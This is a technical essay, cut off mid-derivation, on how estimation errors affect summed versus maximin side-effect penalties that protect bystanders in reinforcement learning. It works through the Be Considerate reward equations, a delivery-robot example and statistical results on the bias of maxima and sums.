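# Estimation errors in maximin and summed penalties for harm to bystanders

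## How a penalty for harming bystanders is built from estimates

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score when its actions damage something outside its task. Designers need one in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule that maps every situation to an action. The reward normally covers little besides the task. If a designer rewards a household robot for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot loses no reward for breaking the vase.

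Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for penalties that work without a list. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed rewarding an agent for keeping its own future options open. They argue that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do a different job in the same place. For example, a robot that has smashed a vase can't later put flowers in it.

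But the agent's own options are an imperfect stand-in for other people's. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a simulated kitchen where one agent's cooking leaves peanut contamination and the next cook has an allergy. An agent with no side-effect term left the mess. An agent that protected only its own future cooking took one extra step to clean, but the allergic cook still could not use the kitchen. The agent whose reward included the next cook's prospects took two steps and disinfected the kitchen.

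A penalty for harming bystanders depends on how much an action takes away from them, where bystanders are the people (or other agents) whom the agent's behavior affects. The agent can only estimate these losses, and it must combine many estimates into one number. It can add them up, or it can take the largest, which protects whoever stands to lose most. Estimation errors affect the two rules differently, which can change what the agent does.

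### The reward in *Be Considerate*

A value function gives, for each state of the world, the total reward someone can expect to collect from that state onward under a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted. If a robot carries away the only key to a workshop, the new state has a lower value for everyone who needs the workshop.

The equations are set out most fully in the preprint that preceded the conference paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues' *Be Considerate* (2021). It assumes two stages. First the acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, s′, where its task is over. Then other agents act, each following a fixed policy. The acting agent has a finite set of candidate value functions V for those others, with a probability P(V) on each. A candidate can stand for one person, for one guess about what a single person values, or for some aggregate of a group.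 On reaching s′ the agent receives

r_value = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)  (Equation 1)

Here r₁ is the ordinary task reward and γ is the discount factor. Before the terminal state the agent gets only α₁ · r₁. The two weights α₁ and α₂ are what Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the agent is back to its task reward and is oblivious to everyone else; with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward entirely. Equation 1 also pays the agent for making others better off, so strictly it is a bonus as much as a penalty. (Equations 2 and 3 are a version that uses the worst candidate value function and a version that counts only reductions.)

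Equation 4 separates the individuals. Write V_i(s′) for the expected value of the final state to agent i, averaged over the candidate value functions for that agent. Each agent gets its own coefficient:

r′_value = α₁ · r₁ + γ · Σ_i α_i · V_i(s′)  (Equation 4)

The preprint illustrates this with a garden. Three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses another 20 points each time someone tramples it. When the acting agent's coefficient for agent 2 is 0, it walks through the flowers. At 1 it goes around. At 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the long way. Keeping agent 3 off the flowers is worth 20 points at a coefficient of 1, too little to justify the fence, but 200 at a coefficient of 10.

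Equation 5 replaces the sum with a minimum:

r_min = α₁ · r₁ + γ · min_i α_i · V_i(s′)  (Equation 5)

In Equation 5, only the worst-off agent counts. The idea comes from the maximin rule in welfare economics, often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, under which a society is judged by the position of its worst-off member. Alamdari and colleagues ran no experiment with Equation 5, and the conference version mentions the rule only in words. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, a later restatement by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), again offers the rule as an option, along with a "generalized Gini" rule that gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns.

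### From values to losses

Equation 5 uses values, but a penalty uses losses, which must be measured from a reference state, or baseline. Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Another option is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, but Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* that this baseline can penalize the same act repeatedly. They instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step (the no-op), so the no-op's penalty is zero by construction.

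Call the baseline state s_b and the state after action a s_a. The loss to bystander i is

L_i(a) = V_i(s_b) − V_i(s_a)

and it is negative if the action helps. Summing over bystanders gives Σ V_i(s_a) = Σ V_i(s_b) − Σ L_i(a). The first total on the right is the same for every action, so the action with the highest total value is also the one with the smallest total loss, and the baseline has no effect on the ranking.

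Subtracting the baseline does matter when taking a minimum. Each person's change in value from the baseline, V_i(s_a) − V_i(s_b), equals −L_i(a). The smallest −L_i(a) is minus the largest L_i(a), so maximizing the worst change in value is the same as minimizing the largest loss, which is the maximin penalty. Equation 5 instead compares levels, without subtracting the baseline. Suppose an action lowers one resident's value from 2 to 1 and another's from 10 to 5. With equal coefficients, Equation 5 uses the first resident's final value of 1, while the maximin penalty uses the second resident's loss of 5. The two agree in general only when everyone starts from the same baseline value.

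The coefficients in Equation 5 also need care because they are inside the minimum. If values are positive, raising α_i makes agent i look better off and so less likely to set the reward. This problem does not arise in grids where every step subtracts a point, because the values are mostly negative. It also does not arise with positive losses, where a larger coefficient always gives a larger weighted loss.

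Power grid operators already face the same choice between minimizing a sum and minimizing a maximum. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, consider households with solar panels whose output the operator must sometimes cut. Each household's loss is the gap between what it could generate and what the operator accepts. Minimizing the total gap gets the most renewable power onto the grid, while minimizing the largest gap spreads the cuts as evenly as the grid's limits allow.

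### What the experiments did with the value functions

The clearest result in the preprint comes from a grid modeled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to build a box, which takes wood, a hammer and entry to a factory, and there is only one key to the factory. When the caring coefficient for the second agent was below about 0.011, the acting agent finished its box and left with the key. It scored −24 and the second agent, unable to finish, scored −123, for a total of −147. When the coefficient was between that threshold and 1, the acting agent returned the key on its way out. Its score fell by 1 to −25, the second agent's rose by 90 to −33, and the total rose to −58. As expected, the threshold is about 1/90, the coefficient at which the second agent's weighted gain equals the acting agent's loss. Above a coefficient of 1, the acting agent waited and let the other go first, which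 swapped their scores and left the total at −58.

In that run the two agents moved at the same time, so Alamdari and colleagues used the second agent's step-by-step rewards in place of a value function, and they specified its policy by hand. They also tested Equation 1 itself, with the agents taking turns, at about 700 settings of α₂ between 0 and 7. Low settings again helped the second agent a lot while reducing the first agent's reward only a little. At high settings the first agent hauled extra materials to the factory for the second, and lost more reward than the second gained.

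These experiments show that the reward produces considerate behavior when the agent's information about others is right, but they don't test what happens when it is wrong. For the turn-taking runs, the experimenters first trained the other agents, for 400,000 steps in the box-building grid, and then gave the resulting value functions to the acting agent. The grids were small and deterministic. In the conference version, Alamdari and colleagues say that the acting agent is either certain of the future value function or considers a small number of possibilities. The preprint lists as a limitation that it does not address how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution over value functions. The conference version adds that an inaccurate distribution may lead to harmful behavior.

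### Where the errors come from

Outside such grids the agent has an estimated loss for each bystander:

L̂_i = L_i + b_i + ε_i

The bias b_i is the average amount by which the estimate lies above or below the truth. The noise ε_i is random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. More data of the same kind usually reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) give a mathematical version of that split in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. They study a learner that infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviors when part of the situation, such as a person's beliefs or mood, is hidden. Their bound on the error includes a statistical part that vanishes as the number of comparisons grows, and a part from the learner's imperfect model of the hidden situation, which more comparisons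 do not remove. It also includes a bias that the method introduces deliberately to keep the estimation stable when data are sparse.

An agent that meets strangers usually has little data about them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes one response, *reward factorization*, in which a system first learns a set of base reward functions and then estimates only a new user's weights on them. After each answer, the system keeps a confidence set, the range of weights still plausible for that user. It picks the next question where the predicted preference could still vary most, but a robot on a sidewalk seldom gets to ask even one question.

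A robot has to infer people's goals from what they do, and a wrong model of their behavior causes lasting errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that many different combinations of goals and decision habits can explain the same behavior. A resident who steps off the sidewalk when a robot approaches may not mind it or may be afraid of it, and more observations of stepping aside will not settle which. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models of human behavior are all wrong to some degree, so they may lead to systematically flawed inferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that many earlier models also assume people's habits stay fixed, which is not true of someone who is still getting used to the robots.

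Even if the agent has the right goals for a person, it must estimate how much reward that person can expect from each state, which introduces further errors. In a small grid it can learn a separate number for every state, but on a street it has to generalize from states it has seen to states it hasn't. Tong and colleagues avoid estimating other people's values because they consider them hard to obtain. Their agent invents random reward functions, learns from its own experience how good each state is for achieving them, and applies those numbers to the other agent's position. This worked in their grid, where the other agent was stuck in a vat and the acting agent had learned what being stuck was like. It would presumably work less well for a resident in a wheelchair, because a robot may never have experienced the difficulties that a blocked curb ramp causes them. The resulting error would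 be a bias that more of the same kind of experience would not correct.

Scale is another source of error. Both versions of *Be Considerate* raise the general problem that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales. They suggest that the caring coefficients could correct for this, but concede that suitable values may be hard to find. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) states that people's utilities are comparable if and only if they can all be expressed in a common unit. In the scheme of Hall and colleagues, a sum requires that one unit of cost mean the same for everybody, while a maximum requires only a correct ranking of who is worse off. A scale error can distort either one, and it grows with the loss. An agent that counts one resident's losses at double their proper size is off by 1 when the true loss is 1 and by 10 when it is 10.

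### A delivery robot and ten residents

Sidewalk delivery robots are a convenient test case because their side effects fall on people who didn't order anything. In late summer 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a cluster of them blocking her way. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the operator, Coco, said an error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station.

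In this invented example, a robot has one delivery to make, worth 3 units, and ten residents live along its possible routes. One unit is as bad as being held up for a minute, and it means the same for every resident. If the robot takes the main street, all ten residents have to step aside, at a true loss of 0.5 each. If it takes the alley, it blocks a ramp that one resident depends on, at a true loss of 4, and the other nine lose nothing. The robot can also stay put (the no-op), which delivers nothing and causes no loss. It picks the option with the highest delivery value minus penalty.

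| Option | Total loss | Average loss | Largest loss | Score with average | Score with largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alley | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.6 | −1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is the summed penalty divided by the number of residents, so it is on the same scale as the largest loss. With perfect information, the robot takes the alley under the summed penalty. Under the maximin penalty, it takes the main street and ranks staying put above blocking the ramp.

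But the robot has only estimates of the true losses, ten for each route. Each estimate has a standard error of σ = 1, and in the simplest case the errors are independent and unbiased. The zeros for staying put are exact because they follow from the choice of baseline. A typical error is twice the largest loss that the main-street route causes any one resident, and a quarter of the loss that the alley route causes the resident who needs the ramp.

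## How estimation errors pass through a sum and through a maximum

Suppose the delivery robot is evaluating a single route. It puts its ten estimated losses into the penalty as if they were true, which produces what statisticians call a plug-in estimate. To isolate how the penalty rule affects the errors, we assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and equally noisy, and that their errors are normally distributed (following the bell curve). Unequal or shared errors would change some of the results.

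### Adding up the losses

The error in the estimated total is the sum of the individual errors, ε₁ + … + ε_n. Each error has mean zero, so the estimated total is unbiased. The variances of independent errors add up to nσ², so the total's error has a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing the total by n gives the average loss, which has an error with a standard deviation of σ/√n.

As the agent adds more bystanders to the sum, the typical error in the estimated total grows, while the typical error in the average loss per head shrinks. With σ = 1, the estimated total for ten residents is typically off by 3.2 and the average by 0.32. For a hundred residents, the figures are 10 and 0.1. Errors partly cancel in the total too, since a hundred errors of 1 in the same direction would put it off by 100.

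The noise in the summed penalty grows with the number of residents, while the task reward stays the same size. The robot's delivery is worth 3 units, and the total for ten residents already has a standard error slightly larger than that. If a designer uses the average instead, a loss of 4 to one resident counts as 0.4 among ten people and 0.04 among a hundred. Dividing by n shrinks the harm and the noise by the same factor, so the harm is no easier to detect.

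How much the errors matter depends on the size of the total harm relative to the noise in the sum, which is σ√n for n bystanders. If one person loses L and nobody else loses anything, this ratio is L/(σ√n), which falls as bystanders are added. If everybody loses the same amount ℓ, the total harm is nℓ and the ratio is ℓ√n/σ, which rises. The errors therefore shrink relative to the harm only if the total harm grows faster than √n.

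### Taking the largest loss

The maximum of unbiased estimates can be too high on average, even with only two bystanders. Suppose that neither loses anything and that each estimate is off by +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The larger estimate is +1 in three combinations and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5, although the true largest loss is 0. The sum of the two estimates averages 0, which is the true total.

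The general reason is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph never curves downward, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average, and the maximum is convex. A more direct argument is that the largest estimate can never be smaller than the estimate for the person who really loses most. That person's estimate is right on average, so the largest estimate is, on average, at least the true largest loss. The average is strictly larger whenever somebody else's estimate has a chance of exceeding that person's.

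In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) apply the same inequality to companies that test two versions of a product and keep the one with the better result. The bias there exaggerates a benefit, whereas in a maximin penalty it exaggerates a harm.

When all n bystanders have the same true loss, the largest estimate equals that loss plus the largest of n errors, so its bias is σ times the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* notes that this quantity has no general formula unless n is small, so the larger entries in the table come from numerical integration. All entries are illustrative values for σ = 1.

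| Bystanders | Error of total | Error of average | Bias of maximum | Spread of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.51 | 0.43 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the largest estimate around its biased mean. It shrinks as n grows. With a hundred bystanders who lose nothing, the maximin penalty is near 2.5 almost every time, so repeating the estimate with fresh noise would not reveal the bias.

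The bias grows slowly, and a short derivation gives a ceiling for it. For any positive number t, exp(t · max ε) is at most the sum of all the exp(t · ε_i), because the largest is one of the terms. For normal errors that sum has expectation n · exp(t²σ²/2). Jensen's inequality, applied this time to the exponential function, then gives

t · E[max ε] ≤ ln n + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2 ln n)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives E[max ε] ≤ σ√(2 ln n). This bound is 2.15σ for ten bystanders and 3.03σ for a hundred, somewhat above the true values. The bound and the true value converge slowly as n grows. Going from a hundred bystanders to a million raises the bias only from 2.5σ to about 4.9σ.

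That slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors rare. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) shows that, even without normal errors, the bias lies between zero and √((n − 1)/n × the sum of the variances). With equal variances the upper limit is σ√(n − 1), or nearly 10σ for a hundred bystanders. So the table would be a poor guide for an agent whose estimates are occasionally very wrong.

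### When one bystander clearly loses most

Estimation errors bias the maximum most when the true losses are equal. If one person loses far more than everyone else, the largest estimate is nearly always the one for that person, and that estimate is unbiased.

Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, worked out formulas for the maximum of two normal variables. Write L₁ for the larger true loss and L₂ for the smaller. With independent errors of equal size,

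E[max(L̂₁, L̂₂)] = L₁ + a · [φ(α) − α · Φ(−α)]

where a = σ√2 is the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates, and α = (L₁ − L₂)/a is the gap between the true losses in units of a. The symbol φ stands for the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−α) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −α. It is also the probability that the wrong bystander has the larger estimate.

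Everything after L₁ is bias. With σ = 1, the bias is 0.56 when the two losses are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1, 0.05 when they differ by 2, and below 0.01 when they differ by 3. At a difference of 3, the bystander with the smaller loss has the larger estimate in fewer than 2% of cases.

Clark offered approximations for the maximum of more than two variables. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) applies one of this kind to maps of uncertain terrain height. The method takes the maximum of the first two variables, treats the result as normal with the correct mean and variance, combines it with the third, and so on. The maximum of two normal variables isn't normal, so the order of the variables can affect the answer, but in that paper's tests changing the order typically moved the mean by less than 0.1%.

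The robot's two routes are at opposite ends of this range. On the main street, all ten residents lose 0.5, and the largest estimate averages 0.5 + 1.54 = 2.04, about four times the true figure. In the alley, one resident loses 4 and nine lose nothing, and the largest estimate averages about 4.01. Almost all of the bias falls on the main street, where no single person is badly off, so the estimated maximin penalties differ by only about 2 on average, while the true ones differ by 3.5.

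### From the average to the maximum

The average and the maximum are two ends of one family of formulas, which makes it possible to ask what holds for both. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, uses the term *malfare* for the overall harm to a population, as a counterpart to welfare. Cousins measures it with a power mean. With equal weights and no negative losses, that is

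M_p = ((L₁^p + … + L_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average. As p rises, large losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. For the alley, M_p is 0.4 at p = 1, 1.26 at p = 2, 3.18 at p = 10 and 4 at infinity. For the main street it is 0.5 at every p, because everybody loses the same amount. The ranking reverses at about p = 1.1, above which the alley is the worse route.

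Cousins derives the family from a list of conditions. Malfare should go up when anybody's loss goes up. People unaffected by a choice should not influence how it ranks. Doubling every loss should double the malfare, and if everybody loses 1, the malfare should be 1. Together with symmetry and continuity, these conditions leave only power means. A further condition, that evening out losses without changing their average must never increase malfare, restricts p to 1 or more.

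The total is outside the family, because it equals n when n people each lose 1. The maximum is a borderline member, because it doesn't rise when anyone but the worst-off person becomes slightly worse off.

If no estimate is off by more than ε, then no power mean with p ≥ 1 is off by more than ε, a property known as Lipschitz continuity. The estimated maximum can't be more than ε too low, because the estimate for the person who truly loses most is within ε of the true maximum. It can't be more than ε too high, because nobody's estimate exceeds the true maximum by more than ε. The error in the average is at most the average size of the individual errors. The total for n people can be off by as much as nε, which happens when every estimate is off by ε in the same direction.

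The maximum is never wrong by more than the largest single error. When there are many errors, the largest is likely to be big, and this bound can also be needlessly pessimistic. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, gives an example with a minimum, where the same bound applies. One group's welfare is 4, give or take 1, and another's is 9, give or take 8. The bound only shows that the error is at most 8. But the true minimum must be between 1, the lowest possible value for the second group, and 5, the highest possible value for the first. Since the estimated minimum is 4, the error is at most 3.

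### Why the bounds look the same for both rules

In the 2022 paper, Cousins also bounds the average value of the plug-in estimate. Suppose the agent has m observations for each of n groups, where a group can be a single bystander. Let r be the range of losses that one observation can show, and v the variance of one observation, the same for every group. Then for any p ≥ 1,

M_p ≤ E[M̂_p] ≤ M_p + r · ln(en)/(3m) + √(2v · ln(en)/m)

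where e is the base of natural logarithms. The left inequality is Jensen's again, since power means with p ≥ 1 are convex. The right one limits the upward bias. With more data the term containing r shrinks faster than the last one, and √(v/m) is just the standard error σ of one estimate. For large samples, then, the limit on the bias is about σ√(2 ln(en)), or 3.35σ for a hundred bystanders.

That limit doesn't depend on p, so it is 3.35σ for both the maximum and the average. This is reasonable for the maximum, which has a true bias of 2.51σ when the losses are equal and the errors are normal, but the average has no bias. Similarly, Cousins's bounds on the size of the error, again without the r term, give a margin of about 4.1σ with 95% probability for a hundred bystanders, whichever rule the agent uses. With independent normal errors, the correct margin is about 3.3σ for the maximum of equal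 losses and 0.2σ for the average.

The explanation is in the proof, which first uses a union bound to find a margin wide enough to hold for all n estimates at once. To keep the chance of any failure below δ, it allows each estimate a failure chance of δ/n. It then applies the guarantee that a power mean is off by no more than the largest individual error. An average's error reaches that limit only if every individual error is equally large and in the same direction. Independence makes this extremely unlikely with a hundred bystanders, but a union bound doesn't use independence, so it would also hold if all hundred estimates had the same error and the average were as unreliable as one estimate.

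Two estimation errors can differ greatly in size and still have the same upper bound, so equal bounds for the average and the maximum don't show that the two are equally hard to estimate. When the groups have unequal variances, even the bounds differ, because the bound for the maximum depends on the noisiest group and the bound for the average depends on the typical group.

### No estimator removes the bias completely

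Subtracting a fixed amount from the largest estimate doesn't reliably correct its bias, because the right deduction depends on how far apart the true losses are, which is unknown. If all hundred bystanders had the same true loss, the right deduction would be 2.51σ. Deducting that much when one person is clearly worst off, with a loss of 5σ, would remove about half of that loss from the estimate.

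Cousins states that no unbiased estimator of malfare exists in general, and the average is an exception because it is linear. The result for a maximum is much older. Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, credit Blumenthal and Cohen with proving in 1968 that no unbiased estimator exists for the smaller of two normal means. Flipping the signs gives the same result for the larger. Blumenthal and Cohen's *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means* (1968) compares the bias and mean squared error of five estimators of the larger mean, including the plug-in estimator.

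Hirano and Porter extend the proof to more than two means and to correlated errors. An estimator is any rule that turns the noisy data into a number. Its expected value depends on the true losses, and with normal noise a small change in a true loss changes all the probabilities smoothly, so a plot of the expected value against one person's true loss has no corners. But if the first bystander's loss is 2 and the second's rises from 0, the true maximum stays at 2 until the second loss reaches 2 and then starts to climb, which makes a corner. A curve without corners can't match that line everywhere, so every estimator is biased for at least some true losses.

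The bias shrinks as more data improves the estimates, but Hirano and Porter show that near a tie some of it remains comparable in size to the standard error. An agent designer can also make the bias as small as they like for any given set of true losses, but Doss and Sethuraman showed in 1989 that when no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose bias vanishes must have a variance that grows without limit. This happens for all true losses, including those far from a tie. The designer may well want to trade some bias for variance, but correcting too much makes the penalty useless.

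Economists have found the same bias in practice. Hirano and Porter describe Haile and Tamer's work on auctions, where the bids give several upper limits on the share of bidders who value the item at or below a given price. The smallest limit is the most informative, but estimates of it tend to be too low, and Haile and Tamer noted that the bias can be quite severe at realistic sample sizes.

### Harm to one person and harm to everybody

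Summing is not necessarily the safer rule, even though the total is unbiased, the average is precise, and the maximum has a bias that no estimator can entirely remove. An unbiased penalty can still fail to reflect a serious harm. The next table gives an illustrative calculation for a hundred bystanders with σ = 1. Each entry is the average estimate, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| True losses | Estimated total | Estimated average | Estimated largest loss |
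|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses anything | 0 ± 10 | 0 ± 0.1 | 2.5 ± 0.4 |
| One person loses 5 | 5 ± 10 | 0.05 ± 0.1 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |
| Everybody loses 0.5 | 50 ± 10 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 3.0 ± 0.4 |

When one person loses 5, the agent estimates that person's loss well, with a standard error of 1. Adding the estimates for 99 people who lose nothing introduces enough error to obscure the loss. The estimated total is below zero in about 31% of cases, so an agent that subtracted it as a penalty would receive a bonus for the harm. The largest estimate, by contrast, is usually well above 2.5, its typical value when nobody loses anything.

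When everybody loses 0.5, the total is five standard deviations above zero, so the harm is easy to detect. But the largest estimate rises by only 0.5, which is about as much as it varies by chance.

We can compare the two rules by setting an alarm threshold for each at the level that a harmless action would exceed 5% of the time. That threshold is 16.4 for the total and 3.3 for the largest estimate. When one person loses 5, the total exceeds its threshold in 13% of cases and the maximum in 96%. When everybody loses 0.5, the total exceeds its threshold nearly every time and the maximum in 24% of cases.

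The difference grows with the number of bystanders. Suppose a designer wants to catch a harm 95% of the time with the same rate of false alarms. Among a hundred people, a loss to one person has to reach about 33 to be caught that reliably using the total, but only 4.9 using the maximum. Among ten thousand people, the figures are 329 and 6.0. If the loss falls equally on everybody, it has to reach only 0.33 per person using the total, but 1.4 using the maximum, among a hundred people. Among ten thousand, those figures are 0.03 and about 1.

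Some of the contrast comes from the values behind the rules rather than from noise. Even with perfect information, a maximin penalty treats a loss of 0.5 to everybody as no worse than a loss of 0.5 to one person, and a summed penalty treats a loss of 5 to one person as equal to a loss of 0.05 to each of a hundred people. If the agent did spread a total loss of 5 that thinly, both rules would usually fail to detect it. The total would again detect it in 13% of cases, and the maximum in about 6%, which is barely above its false alarm rate.

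A designer who chose a summed penalty after accepting the value judgments it implies would presumably still want the agent to respond to a loss of 5. With a hundred noisy estimates, the agent mostly can't. A designer who chose a maximin penalty can't rely on its size either, since an action that harms nobody receives a penalty of 2.5 units on average.

An intermediate power mean gives up some of each advantage. With p = 2, the agent squares the estimates, averages the squares and takes the square root. The noise alone adds σ² to the average square, so the result is also biased upward, to about 1 when nobody loses anything. With the same 5% rate of false alarms, it catches each harm in the table about half the time. The rates match because the squared losses add up to 25 in both cases. Squaring also turns a negative estimate, which suggests a gain, into an apparent loss.

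Statisticians who study sparse and dense signals face a closely related problem. They have n noisy measurements and want to know whether any of the true values differ from zero. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, analyze the sparse case, in which fewer than about √n true values are nonzero. Their results are for very large n and for signals not much bigger than the largest errors noise alone would produce. In that setting, a test based on the total fails. A test based on the maximum does as well as any test can when fewer than about n^(1/4) values are nonzero, but between n^(1/4) and √n it misses some signals that other methods detect. For ten thousand bystanders, these boundaries are roughly 10 and 100 people.

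*Global Testing under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) extends the comparison to regression problems. They find that the classical sum-of-squares test is close to the best possible when more than about √n values are nonzero and their signs are unknown. An agent that knows all the effects are losses can do better by adding them without squaring, which is why the total outperforms the p = 2 mean when everybody loses 0.5.

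Donoho and Jin's own proposal, higher criticism, adapts to how many values are nonzero. It counts how many measurements exceed each of a range of thresholds, then finds the count that would be most surprising if there were only noise. An agent could use it to detect both a severe loss to one person and a moderate loss to a few dozen. But it only gives evidence that somebody has lost something, and a penalty also requires an estimate of how much.

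## Unequal, shared and heavy-tailed errors

A delivery robot may have watched one resident step aside two hundred times and another only once. Its estimate for the second resident is much noisier, but the calculations above used the same σ for both. They also assumed independent, normal errors, although a robot probably makes all its estimates with one model and occasionally gets one wildly wrong.

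### Unequal noise

Unequal noise leaves a sum of harm estimates right on average. The variances add, so the noisiest estimates account for most of the error in the total. With a maximum, unequal noise also affects whom the agent treats as worst off.

Two residents are too few to show this. If their true losses are equal, the difference between their estimates is as likely to be positive as negative, so each has the larger estimate half the time, however noisy either one is. With a third resident, the noise starts to matter. Suppose residents A, B and C lose the same amount, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for A and B and 2 for C. C looks worst off if C's error exceeds both of the others. The two differences, ε_C − ε_A and ε_C − ε_B, both contain ε_C, which gives them a correlation of r = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r are both positive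 with probability

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

C has the largest estimate 40% of the time, and A and B each have it 30% of the time. By symmetry, C also has the smallest estimate 40% of the time, so it is in the middle only 20% of the time.

At the other extreme, a resident whose loss the robot knows exactly looks worst off only when everybody else's error is negative. The probability of this is 1/2 with two residents, 1/4 with three and 1/512 with ten. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same figures for an auction, where the bidder with the highest estimate wins. In one example, ten bidders value the same item with noise that ranges from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest bidder wins 20.5% of the time and the most precise wins 0.85%.

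Suppose all ten residents in the robot example lose the same amount, and the standard error of one resident's estimate rises from 1 to 3 while the others stay at 1. The robot then picks that resident as worst off 31% of the time, and each of the others about 8% of the time. The bias of the maximum rises from 1.54 to 2.10. The total's standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.2, and half of its variance comes from that one resident's estimate.

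Statisticians know this pattern from rankings. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, points out that the US counties with the lowest and the highest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move it from one end of the ranking to the other. Wainer and a colleague also ranked 1,662 Pennsylvania schools by reading scores. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest (3% of the total), about four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Nine of the 50 worst were also among the 50 smallest.

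A maximin penalty uses only one end of such a ranking, so a resident the robot has little data on can get too much protection. The robot then detours around someone who barely minds it, perhaps into the path of people it has more data on. *Assessment of spatial variation of risks in small populations* (Riggan, Manton and colleagues, 1991) describes the same problem in environmental policy. If an agency uses local death rates to decide where to clean up first, uncertainty in those rates makes its choices erratic and also biases them toward the smallest populations.

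An error in the other direction makes the agent overlook the person. In the alley, the ramp user loses 4. If everybody's standard error is 1, some other resident looks worse off than the ramp user only 2% of the time. If the ramp user's standard error is 3, that happens 21% of the time.

This is most harmful when the effects on the people with the most to lose are also the hardest to estimate. Bokelmann and Lessmann (2023), in *The impact of heteroskedasticity on uplift modeling*, believe this pattern occurs in advertising. They used data from a randomized trial with about 14 million observations to predict how much an advertisement would change each person's chance of buying. The people most likely to buy anyway responded most to the advertisement, but their purchases were also the hardest to predict. Some of them ended up in the 5% with the lowest predicted effect, so an advertiser would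 have done better to target both ends of the ranking. Bokelmann and Lessmann could not observe the noise in the predictions directly, but when they simulated an advertisement that had no effect on anyone, the people with the noisiest outcomes again filled both ends.

Something similar is plausible for bystanders. Cousins notes that marginalized groups are often understudied, which leaves less data about them. A person with an unusual disability may be badly affected by a blocked ramp and also rare in the robot's data. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) says that shrinkage, which moves noisy estimates toward a typical value, makes such people less likely to rank high. That prevents overprotection, but *Making the cut* (2013) warns that ranking by shrunken estimates favors units whose estimates have little noise, so the agent may more often overlook a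 person it has little data about.

### Shared errors

An agent that uses one learned model for every bystander will make related errors about them. For example, a robot's model might estimate a resident's loss from observable features such as walking speed or wheelchair use. If training leaves the weight on wheelchair use too low, the robot underestimates the loss of every wheelchair user. In a linear model, which estimates resident i's loss as a weighted sum of the features x_i, an error δ in the weights shifts the estimate by δ · x_i. The errors are therefore identical for residents with identical features and similar for residents with similar features.

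The simplest way to describe this is to give any two errors the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term vanishes as n grows, but the first does not, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The average is as precise as an average of

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

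independent estimates, a number that can't exceed 1/ρ. Arbuzov applies the formula to panels of evaluators who all judge the same thing. At a correlation of 0.9 between their biases, twelve evaluators remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Meanwhile, the random variation from one judgment to the next does average out, to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the panel looks reliable while staying almost as biased as one member.

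To see what happens to the maximum, write each error as

ε_i = σ(√ρ · s + √(1 − ρ) · u_i)

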